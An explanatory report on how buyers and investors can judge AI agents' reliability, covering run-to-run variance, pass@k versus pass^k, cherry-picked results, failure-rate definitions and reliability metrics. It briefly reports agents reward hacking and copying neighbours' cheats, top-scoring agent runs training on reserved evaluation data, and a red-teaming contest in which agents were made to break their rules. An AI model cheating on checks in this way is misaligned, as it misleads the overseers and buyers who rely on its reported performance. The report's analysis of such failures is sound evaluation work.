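A jury's approval may also help an AI agent startup only briefly, because an agent's failure rate is hard to assess in a short pitch. Brattle's *Associate Dr. Matthias van den Heuvel Coauthors Article on Impact of Certification* summarises a study of about 1,000 startups in a Swiss competition, which found that certification had a lasting positive effect on startups whose quality the judges could reliably assess.

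Howell's working paper also breaks the rankings down by criterion. The team ranking was the best predictor of early funding. The presentation ranking also predicted funding, but not whether the company would reach ten employees, be sold or go public, which fits Hu and Ma's results. Only the technology and product ranking predicted whether a startup would be sold or go public. A startup ranked a tenth of the field higher on that criterion was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to do so, against an average of 3%.

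This last result is encouraging for anyone who wants juries to look harder at the product, but it should be read with some caution. The abstract of the 2020 article mentions the overall rankings but not the product scores. Few startups in the sample were sold or listed. Testing six criteria against three outcomes also means 18 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance alone.

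The individual judges behind these rankings often disagree. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2025) covers 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 startups, and some of its data is the same as Howell's. Differences between judges of the same startup accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between startups accounted for the other 38%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.13.

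The average of several judges' scores can still be informative. Gius's figures imply that roughly 30% of the variation in single scores reflects differences between startups that the judges agree on. If r is that share, the corresponding share for the average of n independent judges is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). When r is 0.3, this share is 68% for five judges and 88% for 17, the average panel size in Howell's data.

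Averaging judges' scores only cancels errors that differ from one judge to the next. If an enthusiastic founder sways the whole panel, the average score is too high. A panel of 17 also knows no more than a single juror about failures nobody has measured.

Gius also found that among startups with the same average score, a 20% increase in disagreement between judges went with about a third more funding and no greater likelihood of failure. Disagreement was also associated with higher revenue and a greater chance of being sold or going public, but only among the half of startups with the more unusual ideas. His explanation is that competitors quickly copy an idea everybody likes, so the most valuable ideas tend to have both supporters and doubters. The judges disagreed most about business models and least about teams. A split jury therefore doesn't indicate whether an agent is reliable, since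 jurors can disagree about its pricing while all assuming that it works.

These findings are compatible. The investor who adds two points for enthusiasm still rejects every startup with quality below 6, so the decisions are better than chance even though they favour good speakers. Hu and Ma compared funded startups with one another, while Howell compared everyone who entered. Gius compared startups with equal average scores, so disagreement adds information to the average without contradicting it.

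### Why growth is a poor measure of safety

These studies measure startups' funding, revenue, staff numbers, survival, and sale or listing, but none records harm to customers or third parties. Nate, for example, would have counted as a success by its funding in 2021, although it allegedly automated almost none of its orders.

If a startup's invoice agent pays the wrong account once in 500 invoices, and its 200 customers each receive 1,000 invoices a month, it sends about 400 payments a month to the wrong account. Each customer sees only about two of these errors and may tolerate them if the agent is cheap enough. Unless its contracts make the startup pay for the losses, its revenue can keep growing even as each new customer adds to the harm.

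Over time, more reliable products should be somewhat more successful commercially, because customers leave products that keep failing. This link is weakest for rare, severe failures. If an agent makes a disastrous payment once in 50,000 invoices, a customer with 12,000 invoices a year will wait about four years on average to see the first one, and by then the investor may have sold its shares.

The rubrics behind the data did not focus on this either. About half of Gius's sample comes from the Arizona Innovation Challenge. Under the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Arizona Innovation Challenge First Round Criteria*, a startup gets top marks on product development if it has resolved its design, engineering and manufacturing issues. This criterion measures whether a product is finished, and a finished agent can still fail in use. The competitions took place between 2007 and 2019, before companies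 sold agents built on large language models, so they can show how juries behave but not how well juries judge agents.

### What investors check after the pitch

After a pitch, an interested investor usually investigates the company before signing (due diligence). How much checking is worthwhile depends largely on the size of the investment. The accelerators that Hu and Ma studied invested between $20,000 and $150,000 in each startup. If an outside engineer charged $15,000 to review an agent, the fee would be 15% of a $100,000 investment, but less than 0.4% of the $4 million that each of two funds put into Nate. An early investor may therefore skip the review, so their backing doesn't prove to a buyer that the agent was reviewed.

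There is little evidence on how often investors ask for failure data. Howell, Gius, and Hu and Ma did not record this, and the fund that asked Nate about its failure rate is only one example. But investors can get such data from any of the usual checks if they ask for more than the startup first offers.

Customer references are the easiest check to arrange, but also the easiest for the startup to steer. Suppose a startup has 20 customers, five of them unhappy. If it picks three for the investor to call, all three will probably praise the agent. If the investor picks three at random from the full list, the chance of reaching at least one unhappy customer is 60%. Former customers and the clerks who work with the agent every day are also worth calling, since the executive who bought it may never see its mistakes.

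Usage data are harder to cherry-pick, but a chart of invoices processed may include some that the startup's staff corrected by hand or whose payment the customer later reversed. If the agent started 10,000 invoices last quarter, the investor should also know how many it finished without help and how many payments were wrong.

Customer retention, the share of customers who keep paying, can stay the same even when customers trust the agent less. After a bad month, for example, a customer may keep the subscription but let the agent only prepare payments and have a clerk send them. An investor can spot this by asking what permissions each customer grants the agent and how those have changed.

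A technical review goes deeper, with an engineer reading the code, checking which accounts and systems the agent can reach, and trying to get past its limits. This is a good way to find an access key like the one behind the PocketOS deletion, or a flaw that lets two copies of the agent pay the same invoice. It is much less effective for finding the model's errors, which don't appear in the code. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that every payment above €5,000 needs a person's approval, but has to run the agent many times to learn how often it picks the wrong supplier.

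## Selected runs and repeated runs

An engineer who runs an agent ten times on the same invoice may see it pay the right supplier eight times and the wrong one twice, with nothing changed between runs. The seller can report an 80% success rate, or show one of the eight good runs and let the audience assume the others went the same way. Cherry-picking is reporting the runs, tasks or versions that went well and leaving out the others. It helps the seller because an agent's results vary so much, even when the seller changes nothing.

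### Why identical runs end differently

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most likely token, runs can differ because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and the other requests they are handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen.

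An agent magnifies such differences because each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a programming agent at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens and then differed in the wording of one sentence. The agent then searched a single file in one run and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

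Agents that do office work can also act differently from one run to the next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial written partly for managers, gives the example of a customer support agent that receives the same message several times. It may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation in a third.

Real customers also vary in how they word requests and behave, which can affect an agent's success rate. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) reworded the requests to two kinds of agent and added distractions and corrections, and success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) had simulated customers with different personalities bring the same task to a support agent, which passed half the time with some and every time with others. That experiment illustrates the problem, but its 19 simulations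 are too few to measure it.

Better models may not eliminate the variation between runs. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) hypothesizes that results vary most on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, because runs all succeed on easy tasks and all fail on hopeless ones. As models improve, that edge shifts to harder tasks, which people then give them.

### At least once, or every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Let p be the agent's chance of success in one run of a task, and suppose the runs are independent, so that the result of one run doesn't change the chances in another. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

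pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) distinguish pass@k, which measures whether an agent can complete a task when allowed retries, from pass^k, which measures whether it can succeed repeatedly. The two are equal for a single run but diverge quickly as the number of runs increases.

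| Success per run | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | 43.0% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 91.3% | 78.4% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% | 92.3% |

A seller whose agent succeeds 70% of the time can advertise a 97% success rate if it discloses that the agent gets three attempts at each task. For a buyer with recurring work, the chance that every run succeeds matters more. If an invoice agent has a 97% chance of paying a monthly bill correctly, it has a 69% chance of getting all twelve right in a year.

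*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) presents the figures in the 70% row as a finding. It says "empirical testing" shows that an agent might reach 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3, but it names no agent, benchmark or number of runs. Calculating 1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³ gives the same figures, so they are probably from a worked example that was later mistaken for a test result. The arithmetic is correct, but a buyer can't use it as evidence of how real agents behave.

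The formula usually doesn't fit real agents exactly, because p differs from task to task. Two agents can both succeed in 70% of runs and have different pass^3 scores. If one has a 70% chance on every task, its pass^3 is 34.3%. If the other always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^3 and pass@3 are both 70%. For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of each task's p^k, which is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k. A buyer who knows only the average success rate can't work out pass^3 and has to ask for it.

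The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven current models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra earned full marks all five times on 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Their average scores, which include partial credit, were 67.3% and 63.7%, too close to separate statistically. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that a user who can try several times and check the results would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

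A large k in pass@k can favour an agent that is much worse on a first attempt. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three tasks. One agent has a 0.1%, 70% and 90% chance of solving them, and the other has a 5%, 10% and 25% chance. On a first attempt, the agents average 53% and 13%. With 50 attempts per task, the better agent's pass@50 is about 68% and the worse one's is about 97%, because the worse agent has at least a 5% chance on every task. A seller who chooses k after seeing the results can pick the value that makes its agent look best.

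### Why a few runs give a poor estimate

Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate both measures from n runs of which c succeeded. The standard estimators count groups of runs:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

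Suppose the invoice agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and the seller wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but the estimate from any single test of ten runs can be far off.

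| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

One extra success raises the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, and a second raises it to 100%. The true value is 17%, and the estimate's standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is 30 percentage points. Reducing this to 3 points would take about 500 runs of the same task.

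Simply raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives too high a figure on average. It gives exactly 16.8% when eight runs succeed, but over many tests of this agent it would average about 29%, because lucky results raise the figure more than unlucky ones lower it.

The better remedy is to test many tasks and average the results. With 100 separate tasks of this kind and ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the average estimate falls from 30 points to 3. A pass^8 figure from one task and ten runs is close to worthless, whether high or low. For pass@k, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends at least two to four times k runs per task, and that advice also assumes a benchmark with many tasks.

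### How far a score moves by chance

It is still common to test an agent only once on each of hundreds of tasks, which leaves a good deal of noise in the results. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

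The gap between the best and worst of ten identical passes through the benchmark ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't reliably reduce it. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes by the same agent will differ by at least two points about a third of the time. An increase from 31% to 33% between versions, based on one pass each, is therefore very weak evidence of improvement.

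The number of passes that each version needs follows from a standard formula,

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the improvement to be detected. The constants z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 if testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real improvement. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point improvement takes about nine passes of each version and a one-point improvement takes 36. A ten-point improvement can show up in one.

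The models in that study were open-weight models from 2025, and stronger models may vary less between runs. But few buyers have 500 tasks. If a buyer tests 50 similar ones, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √10, from 1.5 to nearly 5 points, and a buyer who compares two agents only once can easily pick the wrong one.

The problem is worse on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had programming agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Runs of the same pairing typically differed from each other by more than the six pairings' averages did. In comparisons of two pairings with three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

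More runs don't cure everything, though. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in a benchmark score into two parts. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / N) / M

where τ² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average noise within a task. Extra runs shrink only the noise within tasks. In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, rerunning the same 100 tasks would move a model's score by no more than about two points either way, whereas a different, equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could move it by three to five and a half. And the formula assumes that testers draw tasks at random from the work that matters. No number of runs can correct a set of tasks that the seller picked.

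### Repeated runs of agents that operate a computer

An April 2026 study, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured repeated runs outside programming. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, to test agents that read screenshots, click and type. One agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly two tasks in five.

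Three runs of each task with three models gave these results:

| Model | Average success per run | That average cubed | Measured pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

The agents were much more consistent than you would expect from cubing their average scores, because each model solved some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. A seller's critic can therefore mislead as easily as the seller. A critic who cubed a published 70% and called the agent only 34% reliable would have understated its reliability by 27 points here.

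Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then looked for the causes. Removing the randomness from token choice made two smaller models more consistent and a third less so. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions helped all three larger models, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. However, the researchers had the benchmark's scoring rules when they wrote those instructions, and a buyer's staff will seldom know so exactly what counts as success.

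In several of these experiments, the runs were not independent. In one, the agent followed the same prewritten plan in every run of a task. In another, it received a plan that the researchers' software had distilled from its earlier runs, with the successful ones correctly labeled. Runs that share a plan also share its mistakes, so three successes in a row may only show that one plan was good. Another setting let the agent retry up to five times with feedback on what had gone wrong, and counted the whole sequence as one run. This raised Kimi's average from 50.8% to 72.7%. These are legitimate ways to improve an agent, but the scores are for an agent that has had practice or help.

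Repeated runs of a commercial agent are not always independent. An invoice agent with a memory may remember the right supplier from the previous run, and ten runs during one bank outage will all fail. If a seller lets the agent practise on the test invoices and then reports ten straight successes, the seller has measured how well the agent remembers those invoices, not how well it will handle the buyer's new ones.

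### Choosing the run, the tasks or the version

A seller who runs a full benchmark ten times can report the best score instead of the average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will be about 2.3 points above the average. The gain is far larger if the seller picks the best attempt separately for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5% in the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, but would have scored 66.7% if only its best attempt at each task had counted.

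Picking the top score can also select for cheating. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules for using the data, for example by training on records reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. A team that kept the best run without reading the code would very likely have chosen one of them.

The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. Suppose the invoice agent pays 98% of domestic invoices correctly and 60% of foreign ones. It would score 96.1% on a test set with 5% foreign invoices, but only 79% for a buyer half of whose invoices are foreign. This gap can arise without the seller hiding anything, since the test set may match an earlier customer's work.

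Exclusions change the set of runs less visibly. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output. They report 27 such attempts for Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may be reasonable when comparing models, but for a buyer, an agent that keeps working until it hits a limit has failed. If each of those 55 attempts had counted as zero, Gemini's average would have dropped from 40% to roughly 36%.

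Developers can also select which version of a system to report. The best-known dispute over this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models and the votes produce a score for each model. It ranks chatbots, not agents, but the statistics are the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions there and published the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

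They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much a second try can raise a score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. It also argued that new votes after a model's release soon cancel out the advantage, which it put at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives no firm figure for the advantage. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text, and both figures depend on how much they assume the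 versions differ.

Arena is right that noise explains the gap between identical copies, but a company benefits from that noise when it publishes the best of many scores. If 27 identical versions each have a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes correct this error on a leaderboard that keeps testing, but a score in a pitch deck gets no such correction.

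A small company can do the same without meaning to. Say a startup writes 20 versions of its agent's instructions, all equally good, with an 80% chance of success on any task. It tries each version once on the same 50 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 90%. If the startup tests the chosen version again on 50 new tasks, it should expect 80%. The second test takes little effort, and a reviewer can ask whether the startup ran it.

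Published results may also come from a different version than the one on sale. Arena later said that the Llama 4 model it had ranked was customised by Meta to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (notice reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, afterwards told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

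### When the best attempt is the one that counts

Sellers can fairly reply that pass@k is the right measure if the product makes several attempts and throws away the bad ones. A programming agent that writes three fixes, runs the customer's tests and delivers one that passes should get credit for all three attempts. If the tests pass every correct fix and fail every incorrect one, the customer's success rate is pass@3.

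For some uses, one good attempt is enough. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) judges research agents mainly by their best run because the aim is a new insight for a scientific problem, and failed runs waste only computing time.

Most checkers make mistakes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out how to account for them. Let the checker accept a correct result with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt is then accepted and correct with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). If the agent makes N independent attempts and delivers one of the accepted results at random, the chance that it delivers a correct one is

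(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Give the 70% agent a checker that accepts 95% of correct payments and lets through 20% of wrong ones:

| Set-up | Correct payment | Wrong payment | No payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| One attempt, imperfect checker | 66.5% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Three attempts, imperfect checker | 89.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Three attempts, perfect checker | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

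The imperfect checker is well worth having, but retries raise the share of wrong payments from 6.0% to 8.1%, because each extra attempt is another chance for the checker to approve a bad payment. The rate of correct payments never exceeds 91.7%, however many attempts the agent makes. If a wrong payment costs much more than a missed one, the buyer may be better off allowing the agent one attempt and having a clerk handle the rest.

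In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), models given many attempts produced at least one correct answer to nearly every problem, but the usual automatic methods for picking out the correct answer stopped improving before 100 attempts, at a success rate well below that level. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when wrong answers carry a penalty, extra attempts soon bring diminishing and then negative returns, and if the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. This happens because the easy tasks succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a wrong answer is more likely to get past the checker.

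Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected runs that broke the rules and kept the best of three on a separate evaluation set. The result was reliably better than a single attempt, but three runs were far too few to rank the agents. A buyer can therefore benefit from repeated attempts without learning which agent is best.

So a buyer should accept pass@k only if something can detect a bad attempt before it takes effect. Software with thorough tests often meets this condition, as does a form whose totals must match a ledger. The invoice agent meets it in part. While a payment is still a draft, a program can check the amount against the order and the account number against the supplier list, but it can't detect an error in the supplier list itself. Once the agent has sent a wrong payment, a correct second attempt makes the company pay twice.

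Even then, pass@k is an upper limit, and the buyer will get a lower success rate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the shortfall as pass@k minus the success rate after the checker selects a result. That final success rate is the figure to ask for, along with the share of wrong results the checker let through.

### What a vendor has to state

To make a score interpretable, the vendor should state how many runs it covers, how many different tasks they came from and who chose them. The vendor should also list every excluded run with the reason. It should identify the model, harness and settings tested, and say how many other versions it tried on the same tasks. If the agent had several attempts at a task, the vendor should disclose how many and how the winning attempt was selected. It should also report the range of scores across repeated passes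 and the share of tasks that succeeded every time.

A good statement from the invoice agent's seller could cover all of this in a few lines: "Version 4.2, the only version tested on these invoices, processed 200 invoices drawn at random from one customer's March records, five times each. We cleared its memory between runs and allowed no retries. We reran 12 attempts because the bank's test server was down. The agent paid correctly in 94.1% of the 1,000 scored runs, and the five passes ranged from 92.5% to 95.5%. It paid 81% of the invoices correctly all five times." A buyer who reads only "94% accurate" would not know that almost one invoice in five went wrong at least once.

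## Failure rates: what they must state and how rarely they are published

A seller can report every run honestly and still choose what to call a failure. Say the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices in a month. It pays 940 correctly and hands 48 to a clerk because it can't match them to an order. It gets ten payments wrong, but the clerk notices before the money leaves. It sends the remaining two payments to the wrong account.

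| What the seller counts as a failure | Invoices | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any invoice the agent didn't pay correctly on its own | 60 | 6% |
| Any wrong payment, including those the clerk caught | 12 | 1.2% |
| Money sent to the wrong account | 2 | 0.2% |

All three rates are correct. A finance manager planning the clerk's hours needs the 6%, while the 0.2% matters most to whoever has to recover the money. But the 0.2% depends on the clerk, who caught ten of the twelve wrong payments. A buyer who installs the same agent with nobody checking should expect all twelve to go out.

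The 6% has a different flaw, because it counts handing a doubtful invoice to a person as a failure, when that is often what a safe agent should do. If the seller removes that option and the agent then pays 40 of the 48 difficult invoices correctly, the rate falls from 6% to 2%, but the number of wrong payments rises from 12 to 20.

### The denominator and the conditions

The two misdirected payments are 0.2% of the invoices. If the agent takes 20 separate actions on each invoice, a seller who counts actions can report two failures in 20,000, or 0.01%. If the month's invoices total €2 million and the two payments were for €30,000 each, 3% of the money went to the wrong place.

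Two accurate failure rates for the same test can differ widely if they use different denominators. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025), a failure rate of 3.4% per attempt. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported a failure rate of 100% for the same contest because it measured the share of agents that failed at least once.

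The 100% figure is closer to what a determined attacker can achieve, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. But it doesn't help a buyer choose between agents, because almost any agent will fail at least once if enough people attack it for a month. The number of attempts it took to break each agent would be more useful.

Test conditions can change a rate as much as the definition does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Its 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A seller that tests its agent alone could therefore report, in good faith,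 a low cheating rate that might not hold at a company whose agents read one another's work.

A usable failure rate needs a definition of the failure, the number of cases, the test conditions and the severity of the harm. OpenAI's safety document for its Operator agent came close to this. It gave the number of requests and the test conditions, and separated errors that a user could quickly undo from more serious ones.

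### Twelve metrics in four groups

Older industries have long stated failure rates with both a severity and a denominator. The US aviation regulator's target, for example, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite that target as one of the examples they followed. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car making to divide an agent's reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

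| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and computing vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
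| | Environment | How much survives when field names or date formats change |
| | Wording | How much survives when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | Both of these, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
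| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when it did break one |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Four successes in five runs give 0.36.

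An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted metrics that don't depend on capability, but a consistency score is of little use to a buyer without the success rate. Using few runs per task also inflates an erratic agent's score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average.

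Fault robustness compares the agent's accuracy in normal conditions with its accuracy when its tools misbehave:

R = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%. An invoice agent whose accuracy then drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, and so does a much worse agent that drops from 30% to 27%.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does:

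S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If the invoice agent's ten payments that the clerk caught count as low-severity violations and the two that went to the wrong account count as high, then 1.2% of its tasks have a violation, the average severity is 0.375, and the safety score is 0.9955.

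The harm severity metric can mislead on its own. It is 1 minus the average severity, so here it is 0.625. If the seller fixes the ten minor errors and leaves the two serious ones, the agent improves, but the average severity rises to 1 and the metric falls to 0, its worst value. The combined safety score correctly rises, from 0.9955 to 0.998.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but report safety separately, as a hard constraint, so that gains in the other three cannot make up for a loss in safety. If safety were averaged in as a fourth component, an agent that scored 0.80 on each of the other three and never broke a rule would score 0.85. If it then did serious harm in one of every hundred tasks, its score would fall only to 0.8475, a drop few buyers would notice.

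That solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. Four low-severity violations lower it as much as one high-severity violation, whether the high-severity one misdirected €500 or €500,000. So a buyer should also ask for the number of violations at each severity level.

### What the metrics showed for 15 models

The study's general-assistant tasks come from the GAIA benchmark and include finding facts on the web and working with files. The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. Besides the five ordinary runs of each task, the researchers tried five rewordings of every instruction and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

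Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA over two years of model releases. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its behavior varies more.

Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well but varied widely in how they handled reworded requests. This is a problem for a seller whose test set phrases each task only one way, because customers won't all write "cancel my subscription".

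The results on confidence are relevant to the 48 invoices that went to a clerk. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that they succeeded on roughly 80% of the tasks where they stated 80% confidence. Their discrimination, or how well their confidence separated successes from failures, also improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent that states 95% confidence on every invoice and pays 95% of them correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which invoices to hand over.

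The study also shows that some recorded failures came from faults in the benchmark rather than from the agent. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Accuracy was much higher on those 26 than on the full set, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent.

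The study includes too few tasks to provide much evidence about rare disasters. Five runs of each of the 26 tasks make 130 runs, and even if those runs were independent and none contained a severe violation, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such violations would be 2.3%. The study also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

The newest models in it were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. At least one of the newer models is still inconsistent. In programming tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks every time on fewer than half of the tasks where it earned them at least once. This result doesn't show how it performs on the other eleven metrics.

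### One severe error in 100,000

A dispute between the state of Texas and Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, centred on what a published failure rate means. The company sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment and drafts notes for their records. The software writes text for medical staff rather than acting on its own, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here.

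According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading statements generated by an AI model) below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. His office alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was accurate and paid no penalty. The settlement did not establish whether the rate was accurate.

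According to a spokesperson for Pieces, the company selects summaries at random, and a second AI system compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries. Random selection stops the company from picking easy cases, but the physician reviews only what the second system flags. If that system misses half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured one.

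To support a rate this low, reviewers would also have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. By the formula used earlier for demonstrations, that result would put the 95% upper limit at 1 in 100,000.

The "<1 per 100,000" figure also lacks a unit, so it could refer to summaries or to single statements. If it counts statements and a summary contains 50 of them, as many as one summary in 2,000 could contain a severe error. A hospital would also want to know whether Pieces counted errors before or after the physician corrected them, the same distinction that separates the invoice agent's 1.2% from its 0.2%.

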